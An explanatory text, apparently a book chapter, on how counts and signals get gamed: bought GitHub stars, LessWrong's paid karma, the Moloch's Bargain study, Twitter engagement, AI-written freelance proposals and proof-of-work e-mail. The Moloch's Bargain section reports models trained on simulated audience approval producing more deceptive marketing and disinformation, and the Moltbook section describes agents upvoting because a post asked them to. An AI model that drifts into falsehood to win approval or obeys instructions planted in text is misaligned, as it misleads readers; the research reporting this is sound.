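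They built a detector, StarScout, and ran it on 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. It looks for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. The second is lockstep, in which a group contains at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, and each repository gets 25 or more stars from those accounts within 30 days. Any one of these stars looks normal, but the group can be detected because a seller who promises quick delivery has to use the same accounts for one customer after another.

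StarScout flagged about 6 million stars in 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them for lockstep activity. Sellers' accounts also star famous projects as camouflage, so a flagged star doesn't prove that the project paid for it. To account for this, He and colleagues kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars ever received and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. That left 3.81 million stars from about 301,000 accounts in 18,617 repositories. At the peak in July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a suspected campaign.

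The researchers tested the detector without paying sellers by running it on a known malware operation that used fake stars. It found 81% of the operation's 847 repositories and 76% of its accounts. This test measured how much the detector misses, at least among criminals, but not how often it flags legitimate repositories and accounts. To gauge that, the researchers checked which ones had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the repositories in suspected campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample, as were 57% of the accounts, compared with 3.5%.

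The deletions are strong evidence that StarScout finds bad repositories, but weaker evidence that it identifies bought stars. GitHub may have deleted many of the repositories because they spread malware. Most had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably traps for people who downloaded them. The deletions show much less about how accurate StarScout is on an ordinary start-up's repository that is still online. Even at 99% precision, He and colleagues point out, about 180 repositories would be on the list by mistake, and they consider the evidence insufficient for punishing anyone.

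A seller could also escape the lockstep rule by sending each customer no more than 24 stars a month from the same group of accounts. An order of 50 stars would then take over two months to fill, which would not suit buyers who need stars quickly.

Most buyers seem to be in a hurry, as all activity in 84% of the suspected repositories fell within ten days. Among the projects that lasted longer, He and colleagues compared each month's new genuine stars with the fake and genuine stars of earlier months. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. For a 1% increase in genuine stars, the figures were 0.36% and 0.15%. After those two months, a larger stock of old fake stars was associated with slightly fewer new genuine ones. On this evidence, bought stars help a project for less than two months.

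The result is a correlation, and He and colleagues suggest it could mislead because an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that few people want. The short-term benefit may also be overstated. Any bought star that StarScout missed was counted as genuine, so a campaign that ran into a second month could look like real interest. Even so, a two-month benefit may be enough for a founder if an investor is looking at the star count during that time.

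He and colleagues want GitHub to give more weight to stars from active users, or from developers who adopt the software. Their data offer some support for this. Only 229 of the suspected repositories had a linked package in a registry, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Buyers evidently did not bother to fake adoption while stars alone were enough, but the tea campaign suggests that they could easily do so if dependents began to count.

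## Rewards for votes and attention: LessWrong, Moltbook and models trained on an audience

On 1 April 2022 the forum LessWrong offered its users a dollar a vote. Like buying GitHub stars, this put a price on other people's approval, but here the forum itself set the price.

### A dollar a vote on LessWrong

LessWrong's readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the author's karma. The announcement *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* turned karma on new writing into tokens worth one US dollar each. "Good Heart" is a pun on Goodhart's law. Much of the text was an April Fools' joke, including a plan to predict people's future votes and pay them as soon as they opened an account, but the offer of money was real, though many readers doubted it.

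Under the rules, users earned nothing from voting for their own writing, from new accounts' votes or from votes on old posts. They could earn at most 600 tokens and needed at least 25 to cash in. Excluding votes from new accounts stops people from opening an account for every vote, but it also excludes honest newcomers' votes. The rule did not stop people from using second accounts they already had. One user wrote that a test account made the day before could have added $2 to each of their comments, and publicly promised not to use it.

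A voting ring appeared on the first day. It was evidently a joke, since one of its three accounts had "evil sock puppet" in its name. The organisers seized the members' tokens and fined them 1,000 each, about five times what the most successful writer had earned by then. After a mock appeal, they let the two people behind the ring keep what their top-level posts had earned, minus 50.

On 2 April the organisers extended the scheme to a week. They made a vote on a post worth three times a vote on a comment, down from a planned four times, and banned voting rings and fundraising. The fundraising ban was a response to *good heart donation lottery*, in which Gordon Seidoh Worley asked for upvotes to fund a prize draw for donations. LessWrong (2022) lists the lottery post with 72 points and his later post on becoming a staff engineer with 64. Readers who upvoted the lottery post may have wanted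 to move money to charity, whatever they thought of the writing.

Worley had promised to pay out at least $1,000 himself, so he tried to earn some of it back, and at one point was third on the leaderboard. *How I Got So Much GHT* describes his method. He wrote about things he already knew well, spent one or two hours on each post, and avoided controversial or specialist topics, which ruled out AI safety. He posted every day, linked to his earlier posts, and published a second post if the first did badly. He says it also helped that he already had a reputation and that few of the site's best-known authors tried to compete.

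He could usually get 10 to 20 upvotes per post. At three tokens per upvote, that is $30 to $60 for an hour or two of work. A two-minute comment that gets one upvote pays $30 an hour, so even with the multiplier, posts did not clearly pay better than quick comments.

Most of what Worley did wasn't gaming, because he wrote things that people wanted to read. But the payment drew his effort away from subjects that only a few readers could judge, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for work that is measured poorly. *5 Tips for Good Hearting*, a tongue-in-cheek guide, cynically concluded that users should write low-effort posts, since few posts earn more than about 300 tokens however good they are. *taking good heart tokens seriously so help me god* makes the same objection seriously. It argues that paying for karma encourages people to publish more drafts of lower quality, even if the community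 finds every voting ring.

Users disagreed about whether this happened. Several published drafts that had sat unfinished for months, and one reached the site's limit of five posts in a day. One reader said they could hardly keep up with the excellent articles, while another said later that the scheme had produced a lot of poor ones. Nobody rated the posts against those from an ordinary week, so these opinions are the only evidence of their quality.

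The money also made some people comment less, because they didn't want to look greedy, or hesitate to downvote a bad comment, because it felt like taking a dollar from its author. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar risk with a builder who works carefully until someone offers him a bonus.

To police the scheme, the organisers said they would go through the votes at the end of the week for suspicious patterns, and would try to avoid identifying voters. One user found this so threatening that they left the site for the rest of the week and planned to keep controversial opinions to themselves afterwards. The user complained that a playful contest had made such checks seem normal. The organisers replied that they had long monitored anonymised votes and rarely looked up identities.

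The organisers meant the scheme to be temporary. When they extended it, they wrote that over months or years it would harm the site's culture by attracting people with different motives. Those people would also vote, so the payments would eventually distort the votes they were based on. The scheme ended on 7 April. One administrator nevertheless thought karma was a far better guide than page views, and that LessWrong's annual review, which looks back at older posts, was better than either. As far as he could remember, each year's most viewed post had failed the review.

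### Karma among AI agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), it opened in late January 2026 and works much like the forum site Reddit. Its homepage soon displayed 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. *MoltNet* (2026) defines a post's score as its upvotes minus its downvotes, and an agent's karma as a running total of its popularity. The site ranks agents by karma on a leaderboard but doesn't pay them for karma.

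Many Moltbook agents return to the site because OpenClaw, the open-source software that runs them, sends them a scheduled prompt called a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent works through a list of instructions, which can include visiting Moltbook. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints one such routine, in which the agent fetches the 25 newest posts, comments on three, and upvotes everything it finds interesting. It must then follow any agent whose content it has upvoted several times.

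Instructions like these make Moltbook's statistics hard to interpret. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and treats this as confirmation that karma indicates trust among agents. The correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in followers (0.43² ≈ 0.18). It would also arise without any trust if many agents were instructed to follow the agents they had upvoted.

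One early post asked the agents for upvotes and got them in large numbers, though the request took only a sentence to write. Readers on a human forum might have found it funny or irritating, but language models have learned to follow instructions in text, and an agent already told to vote on each visit needs little further encouragement. The votes don't show that the agents wanted to help the author, or even that thousands of separate agents voted.

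Other authors relied on repetition. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found the title "Help my dream come true - uwu queen" on 413 of 20,040 Moltbook posts, or about 2%. Many other posts consisted of set phrases that agents used to verify their identity for a trading platform. David Holtz's *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined the site's first three and a half days and found that about 34% of messages were exact duplicates of widely copied templates. Votes and comments were plentiful, but Holtz found that about 93% of comments received no reply.

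*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* reports that Moltbook deleted about 57,000 spam posts, but discussion still declined after the first weeks. The remaining posts averaged about 32 comments in the first of three phases, 8 in the second and under 2 in the third. Comments became more positive over the same period, perhaps because the less committed participants had left.

Moltbook also tried requiring a little work to post. In the routine described above, an agent that posts or comments may have to solve an arithmetic problem hidden in scrambled text within five minutes, and ten failures lead to suspension. This stops simple scripts that don't use a language model. But a thoughtful agent and an agent that posts the same slogan 413 times can solve the problem equally easily, so by Spence's condition, passing the test is no evidence of a post's quality.

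### Who was pressing the button

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop, which is true of the site's design but misleading about its content. The security company Wiz found in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that one person could register any number of agents. Wiz also found a database flaw that let outsiders take over accounts and alter posts.

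Ning Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), tried to separate human direction from automatic behaviour by looking at when agents posted. For each agent, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. If three gaps last one hour and the next lasts 13, the average is still four hours, but the score is about 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous (about 15% of active agents) and agents above 1 as influenced by humans (about 55%). He could not trace any of the site's famous episodes to a clearly autonomous agent.

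The method detects irregular timing, which doesn't establish who chose the words. An agent may skip a heartbeat because it finds nothing to respond to, and a person can write a slogan for a bot that posts on a perfectly regular schedule. Li also found that four accounts had produced about a third of all comments before Moltbook intervened and their share fell below 1%. Those comments were therefore poor evidence of the community's mood.

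The vote totals were also unreliable. For a time, one account could add many votes to a single post by sending its requests at the same moment, because the system checked for an earlier vote before it had recorded the others. This kind of gaming exploits a vulnerability and has a technical fix, but high scores from the early days, including that of the post with the plea for upvotes, may count some agents many times.

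Researchers also disagree about whether agents respond to karma. *MoltNet* compares each agent's behaviour before and after its most upvoted post, and concludes that agents respond strongly to social rewards. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* finds that individual agents change little in response to those they interact with. The before-and-after comparison can mislead on Moltbook, because a person whose agent has just written a popular post may tell it to write more like it.

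One of the best-connected agents in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) is described in its profile as "speedrunning Moltbook karma". Its owner may have written the profile, which is one reason Moltbook is poor evidence that AI agents want approval. Moltbook is good evidence, however, that a count loses its meaning when creating accounts and casting votes take almost no effort.

### Models trained to win an audience

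Researchers can use a training experiment to answer a question that Moltbook cannot, because they control what the model is rewarded for. An audience's choices can teach a model whatever wins that audience over, just as preference judgements about cited answers can teach it to cite more. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The title refers to Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, whose name some writers use for competition that makes everyone worse off.

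El and Zou set up three contests, in which a model writes a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign message from a candidate's biography, or a social media post about a news article. Another language model plays each member of a simulated audience, based on a short character description. It reads competing texts, writes down that person's thoughts and picks a winner.

They trained two openly available models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes several versions, the audience picks the best, and the model learns to imitate the winners. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the thoughts that audience members wrote about each version, so it learns some of the reasons for a choice as well as the result.

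Neither method asks for false statements, and El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Selection can favour falsehood anyway. Suppose a share p of a model's pitches contain a false claim, and a false pitch beats an honest one with probability q. If the audience compares random pairs, the share of false pitches among the winners is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

If q is 0.5, p′ equals p. With p at 5% and q at only 55%, the share among the winners is about 5.5%. If a model copied the winners perfectly and repeated the process ten times, the share would reach about 12%, even though no audience member had shown more than a slight preference for exaggeration.

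These headline results come from the more striking combinations of model and method, and each percentage is relative to the model before training.

| Contest | Gain in audience response | Rise in unwanted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

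The largest figure, 188.6%, is a relative increase. If 2% of a model's posts had contained disinformation before training, the share would rise to 5.8%. Most posts would still be accurate, but a platform that published a million posts would carry about 38,000 more false ones.

Some of the falsehoods are small. One trained model described a product as made of silicone when the product description did not mention a material, and another raised the death toll in a news story from 78 to 80. Changes like these take no extra effort, and the audience could not check them. Populist rhetoric is harder to classify, because a candidate can attack an elite without saying anything untrue.

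The simulated audience is the experiment's main limitation. The same language model played every customer and voter, so their tastes may be more alike than those of real people with the same descriptions. It may also rate confident, specific prose more highly than people do, in which case the trained models learned to suit its preferences rather than people's. Simulated customers also never receive the product. A real seller who falsely claims a product has a silicone handle has to deal with returns, bad reviews and perhaps a regulator, which lower the long-run reward for lying.

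A language model also identified the false and harmful content. El and Zou compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones and found good agreement, which makes the direction of the results more credible than the exact rates. The experiment shows that a model can become less truthful when its only reward is the approval of an audience that cannot check what it reads. It does not show how much less truthful the model would become with real customers, or with a penalty for claims that the source does not support.

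### What Twitter users clicked and what they wanted

Real people's attention is also a flawed measure. Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and shares. An insulting post may get many replies from people who would rather not have seen it. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues measured this gap between what people engage with and what they want to see on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025).

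In February 2023, the study recruited 806 Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected about ten tweets from each user's timeline as ranked by Twitter's algorithm, and about ten of the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, such as whether its author was angry, how it made them feel about the other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Each user rated both sets, so differences between users cannot explain the results.

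Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users also said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about that side.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's overall selection of tweets to the chronological one, but they did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Engagement therefore carries some information about what people want, but it is misleading on politics, where quarrels attract the most replies. The study compared what users saw and did not track the people who wrote the tweets, so it does not show how many wrote angrily to gain attention.

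Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets already collected for each user, putting first those the user had said they wanted to see. The resulting timeline had less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side. It also had fewer tweets from the other side, because users tended to ask for tweets from people who shared their politics. This ranking might therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see opinions they already hold.

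This ranking only reordered about 20 tweets per person. A platform that chose from millions could produce larger effects in both directions. It would also have to keep asking users for their opinions, whereas it can record clicks without asking. People who ignored the surveys would have less influence on what they see. The 806 participants had no reason to answer strategically, since their answers changed nothing on Twitter. If the answers decided whose posts reached an audience, the people posting could recruit friends or open extra accounts to give favorable answers.

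## Making signals costly: job applications and e-mail postage

Unlike Moltbook's arithmetic test, a written job application used to be some evidence of the applicant's quality. It met Spence's condition because a programmer who understood the job could write a relevant reply to the advertisement more easily than one who didn't. Language models then let everyone write such replies with almost no effort.

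### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers advertise one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Almost none of the applicants had worked for the employer before, so employers had little information with which to judge them.

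A language model graded the proposals on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood how complex it was. The other four concerned general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. The score is

s = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. If a proposal was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker, Galdin and Silbert set its tailoring points to zero. On a small sample, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other.

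They measured effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that time averaged only about a minute and a half. Even so, a proposal scored about 0.4 points higher when the same worker spent twice as long on it.

Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation, or about 3 points, improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the median price was $140. Nearly all of this effect came from tailoring the proposal to the job.

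Employers also had good reason to value tailoring. Hired workers whose proposals scored 3 points higher were about 4.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, after adjusting for price, reputation and country. The link weakened by 41% once Galdin and Silbert also adjusted for the time spent on the application. Employers couldn't see that time, but a tailored proposal gave them some indication of it.

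### After the writing tool arrived

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job advertisement and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who has used it. By 2024, proposals written with the tool scored an average of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

The price cut that had the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation increase in score fell to $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the effect of each point on hiring fell by almost two thirds. Higher scores were no longer significantly associated with better ratings. The later sample of hired workers is much smaller, but the estimate of this association is still too low to be consistent with the earlier one.

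Time spent on the application predicted a five-star rating almost as well as before. But among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer had lower scores. So employers could no longer tell from a tailored proposal which workers had put effort into it.

These comparisons are between two periods that also differed in other ways. For example, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, had a better comparison group, because only some membership plans included the button. They found that using the button raised the similarity between a cover letter and the advertisement by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written well-tailored letters gained less.

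After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their letters by hand got less credit. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of the people who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site.

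Most users of the tool sent its text with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time editing, the chance of a job offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two thirds of the average offer rate for such letters. Employers may notice improvements that a measure of tailoring misses, or workers may edit more carefully when a job suits them.

### What the model estimates about ability

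Nobody observed workers' ability directly, so these findings don't show whether employers ended up with less able workers. Galdin and Silbert estimated ability with a model of the pre-ChatGPT market. In the model, workers differ in ability and in their cost of doing the job, and more able workers find it easier to write a good proposal. Galdin and Silbert infer both traits from the price a worker asked and the time the worker spent applying, assuming that workers chose the price and time to their own advantage.

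They then simulated the same market without informative proposals, so that employers saw only prices and public details such as reputation. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once price mattered more. Public details were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

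The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Workers no longer spent time writing, and employers paid less for the weaker workers they hired. The damage was mostly to able workers, especially those with high costs, whom employers hired 24% less often.

The simulation is an extreme case, because real employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024. Its estimates of ability also depend partly on the effort put into applying, so they may be too low for a good programmer who hates writing applications. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the tool's launch, though they call this result preliminary.

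A rule that asked scholars to explain how they used each source they cite would have the same problem. Writing a plausible explanation once required some knowledge of the source, but a language model can now write one for a paper the scholar has never opened.

### A price for every e-mail

Senders can also be required to spend computing time. To discourage junk mail, Dwork and Naor proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) that a sender's computer should have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco (2017) list two further requirements: solving many puzzles together must save hardly any work, and checking an answer must be easy.

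The best-known version is Hashcash, which the cryptographer Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer tries numbers until a scrambling function, applied to the number, the recipient's address and the time, gives a result that starts with enough binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts, but the recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

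1. **Honest use.** They divided the world's legitimate e-mail by the number of computers on the internet and left out mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt. The average computer sent about 60 messages a day.
2. **The spammer's costs.** A computer cost up to $1 a day to buy, power and connect, and they assumed that a spammer would want another $1 a day in profit.
3. **The spammer's income.** Advertisers paid around 0.005 cents per message, but had once paid 0.1 cents and could afford to again. At three sales per 100,000 messages, 0.1 cents per message comes to $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50.
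4. **The puzzle.** At 0.1 cents each, a spammer needs to send 2,000 messages a day to earn $2. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so each puzzle has to take 43.2 seconds to keep a computer below that number.
5. **The margin.** The limit of 2,000 is 33 times the honest average. But spammers would buy fast machines, which could solve even well-designed puzzles four times as quickly as the slowest honest ones, so the real margin is about 8.

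Spammers can also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require limiting each computer to 250 messages a day. The puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, and the margin would fall to about 4.

Laurie and Clayton compared these margins with one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Depending on the margin, 0.62% or 1.56% of customers sent more mail than the puzzle would have allowed. Many people switch on their computers shortly before sending mail, so they cannot spread the work over a day. On an hourly measure, the puzzle would have inconvenienced 5% or 13% of customers.

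A business over the limit could buy more computers. If each computer costs $1 a day and can send 250 messages a day, a firm that sends 5,000 invoices a day would need 20 of them, at 0.4 cents per invoice, which many firms could afford. But a spammer with hijacked computers would pay almost nothing for the same work. The puzzle would therefore cost honest senders more than dishonest ones, when a costly signal needs to cost dishonest senders more. According to an article on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

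### Charging unfamiliar senders more

Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that such schemes might change the figures but would add many complications. Back was using Hashcash to help genuine messages get past spam filters, without requiring it from every sender.

Later proposals varied how much computation senders had to do. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, wanted to require puzzles mainly for messages that a spam filter finds suspicious. Camp and Liu, whose scheme the CircleID article describes, combined the puzzles with a record of each computer's reputation. They noted that when a computer first sends mail, the chance that it is spam is more than 95%.

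Setting the puzzle's difficulty by the sender's reputation could let regular senders send far more mail than a uniform puzzle does. But honest newcomers, up to one in twenty of the new senders, would have to solve puzzles as hard as the spammers' until they had built up a record. A spammer who hijacked an established computer could also use its good reputation until complaints lowered it.

### Who stays away when applying is expensive

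Employers often assume that a demanding application process discourages unsuitable candidates. *The Selection of Talent* (Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, 2021) tested this with an employer in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The 4,689 participants had phoned about a clerical job paying 1,600 birr ($74) a month. To apply, they had to attend a testing session in person.

J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* summarises the experiment, in which researchers randomly divided the callers into three groups. In the group that received the ordinary offer, 41% applied. The application rate was 11.5 percentage points higher in the group also promised 100 birr (about $4.50) for completing the tests, and 18.7 points higher in the group offered twice the wage.

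The payment raised the average test score, though it should have lowered it if the cost of applying had mainly kept out weak candidates. Caria writes on a World Bank blog that the payment doubled the number of applicants who scored above the 90th percentile of the group with the ordinary offer. The improvement came mainly from women, unemployed people and those with little experience.

These results are experimental, but the explanation for them comes partly from a model. According to Caria's account of an earlier version, an application cost on average up to 13% of a month's wage, including bus fares and lost earnings, and up to 30% of the people not offered the payment could not raise the money. The published article reports that the cost was higher for more able jobseekers and attributes this to "dynamic selection". Able people who can easily afford to apply tend to find work and stop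 looking, so the able people still looking are more often those who find applying expensive.

When applying costs money, both ability and wealth affect who applies. Suppose a job is worth $100 to anyone who gets it, and a test gives an able applicant a 20% chance and a weak one a 5% chance. If applying costs $10, the able applicant expects $20 and applies, while the weak one expects $5 and doesn't. But if the able applicant is so poor that losing $10 hurts her as much as losing $30 would hurt someone better off, she won't apply either. A weak applicant who is rich enough that $10 feels like only $4 will apply. Without the test, both applicants would have the same chance of getting the job, and the cost would select only for wealth.

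A small cost may do less harm. Magnac and He ran an experiment in a real matching market where programmes had to screen their applicants. They found that a low application cost reduced congestion without making the matches worse.

### Effort, fees and deposits

Each form of cost discourages different people and has its own loophole.

| Form of cost | Whom it discourages most | How a gamer avoids it | Honest people it hurts |
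|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, such as a tailored proposal | Those who find the task hard | Getting software to do it | Those with little time |
| Fee, in money or computing time | Those who expect little from each attempt | Using other people's machines or money | Poor applicants and heavy senders |
| Deposit, lost only on proven abuse | Those likely to be caught | Abuse that is hard to prove | Those without savings, and the wrongly accused |

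Of the three, only effort directly tests ability, provided participants have to do the work themselves. The Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* suggests live tests, and Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Both would make poor work harder to hide, but they also take up the employer's time.

A fee is easier to run, but it has to be high enough to discourage weak applicants. Freelancer.com in effect charges one, since free members get 6 applications a month, while $4.99 buys 50 and $8.95 buys 100, or 9 to 10 cents each. If four in ten jobs lead to a hire, the average job pays $108, and each job draws 63 applicants, then an application brings in about 70 cents on average. Even someone with a quarter of the average chance of being hired can expect about 17 cents, which is more than the fee, so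 the fee hardly discourages weak applicants. The $8.95 plan also included the AI writing tool, so the members who could apply most often could also do it with the least effort.

A deposit can separate honest from dishonest participants much more sharply, as in the earlier calculation for citations. Suppose recipients report one spam message in 100 but wrongly report one ordinary message in 100,000. A deposit of 10 cents then costs a spammer 0.1 cents per message on average, enough to cancel the highest price in Laurie and Clayton's calculation. It costs an honest sender a thousandth of that.

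An honest sender still has to put down the money. At 60 messages a day and a week's wait for each refund, $42 would be tied up at any time. A jobseeker in Addis Ababa who could not raise the bus fare would have just as much trouble raising a deposit of the same size, even if the refund were certain. A spammer who hijacked someone's account would also risk the owner's money instead of their own.

Deposits also depend on proof of wrongdoing. Freelancer.com provided the writing tool, so using it was not an offence, and an employer could hardly prove that a tailored letter was insincere. Fabricated citations would be much easier to penalise with a deposit than shallow ones. The evidence for deposits is weaker than for the other two methods, because none of these studies tested a deposit. Laurie and Clayton mention Bonded Sender, a commercial scheme, as a possible solution for mailing lists, but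 give no results.

A signal can be informative even when it costs nothing to send. Horton, Johari and Kircher asked employers about their preferences and showed jobseekers only some employers' answers. Jobseekers used these answers to decide where to apply and how much pay to ask for, and the matches improved. An employer who misstated their preferences would have attracted the wrong applicants, whereas a scientist who buys citations benefits from the deception.

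## Paying later: share vesting and retroactive funding

Delayed payout holds back what participants have already earned instead of asking them for a deposit, so someone without savings can at least take part. The delay gives other people time to check a contribution and lets the payment depend on what happens later.

Delaying payment helps little unless somebody uses the time to check, as Hacktoberfest's waiting period showed. Paying by later results also requires a later measure that is harder to game than the present one. If a university counted a scholar's citations five years after publication instead of one, the scholar could still buy citations shortly before the count. The company that sold citations to the fictional scientist delivered all 50 within 40 days, so a scholar could wait more than four and a half years before placing an order.

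### Pay duration and accounting tricks

Executive pay has the longest record of delayed payout. Much of a chief executive's pay comes as shares and options (rights to buy shares at a set price). The executive cannot sell the shares or use the options until they vest, commonly after three to five years. As Gopalan, Huang and Maharjan (2014) point out in *The role of deferred pay in retaining managerial talent*, an executive who leaves early forfeits whatever has not vested. Unvested shares work much like a deposit the company has paid on the executive's behalf.

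Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, measured how long executives wait for their pay. Their formula is

D = Σ vᵢtᵢ / Σ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value of one part of the year's pay and tᵢ is the number of years until it vests. For salary and bonus, tᵢ is 0. An executive who gets $500,000 in cash and $500,000 in shares that vest together after four years has a duration of 2 years. If the shares vest in four equal yearly instalments, the average wait for them is 2.5 years and the duration is 1.25.

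The study covers large American companies from 2006 to 2009. Chief executives' pay had an average duration of 1.44 years, according to Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*. Gopalan and colleagues compared pay duration with abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that it has not yet received in cash, and abnormal accruals are those that the company's size, growth and assets do not explain. A company can raise this year's profit at the expense of later years by, for example, booking sales early.

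The working paper *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (2012) found fewer profit-raising abnormal accruals at companies whose chief executives had longer pay durations. An increase in duration of one standard deviation (0.967 years) was associated with a decrease equal to 8% of the average. Duration had no significant link with profit-lowering accruals, which fits the idea that executives were inflating results. The link with profit-raising accruals was stronger at small and young companies, whose accounts probably get less scrutiny.

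However, boards choose how long executives wait, and they may choose differently at companies with unusual accounts. In the raw figures, companies with longer durations had higher abnormal accruals, and the relationship reversed only after Gopalan and colleagues adjusted for other differences. They also predicted each chief executive's duration from market-wide share price movements and the pay of other chief executives in the same city. Using these predictions gave a larger effect, but the method assumes that the pay of neighbouring executives has no other connection with a company's accounting. That would be wrong if, for example, companies in the same city used the same auditors.

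### Investment cuts when shares vest

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses a better source of variation, the value of shares and options that vested in each quarter. This value depends largely on grants made years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect a company's current investment opportunities. The main sample has 26,724 observations from 2006 to 2010, each covering one chief executive in one quarter.

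In quarters when the amount of stock vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more of their shares, 16% above the average. Growth in investment, meaning research and development plus net capital spending, fell by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Cutting research raises profit immediately, but the company loses the resulting products only years later.

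The result also holds for grants at least two years old. Boards could hardly have predicted a bad quarter that far ahead, so they probably didn't schedule shares to vest when they expected few good investments. Executives might have been cutting wasteful projects, which would be good for the company. One might then expect operating costs or sales to improve at the same time, but Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in either. This evidence is indirect, since they could not see whether the abandoned projects were any good.

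### When everyone knows the payment date

The two studies are compatible. Longer waits are associated with less manipulation on average, but the incentive to manipulate returns when the wait ends. An executive whose shares vest in March 2030 has little reason to inflate the share price in 2027 but a strong reason to do so in March 2030.

News releases show this most clearly. *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found that chief executives release 20% more discretionary news in months when they are expected to sell shares. All of the extra news is good, and they release less in the month before and the month after. Executives therefore seem to move some good news to the month when it pays them most. The rise in the share price that follows is temporary.

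*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) followed the share price for longer. It studied share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, and takeovers of other companies. The table shows how annual shareholder returns differed, in percentage points, when the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher.

| Event | Two quarters around it | Year 1 after | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
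|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyback | +0.61 | −1.11 | −0.75 | – | – |
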